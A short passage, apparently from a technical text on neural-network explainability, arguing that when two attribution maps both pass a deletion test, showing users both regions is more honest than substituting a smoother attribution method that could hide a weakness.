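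The bottom left cell requires the most judgement. If both maps pass the deletion test on their own images, replacing the attribution method with a smoother one may hide a real weakness in the network. Retraining could remove the weakness. Until then, it would be more honest to show the user both regions and explain that the network can rely on either.
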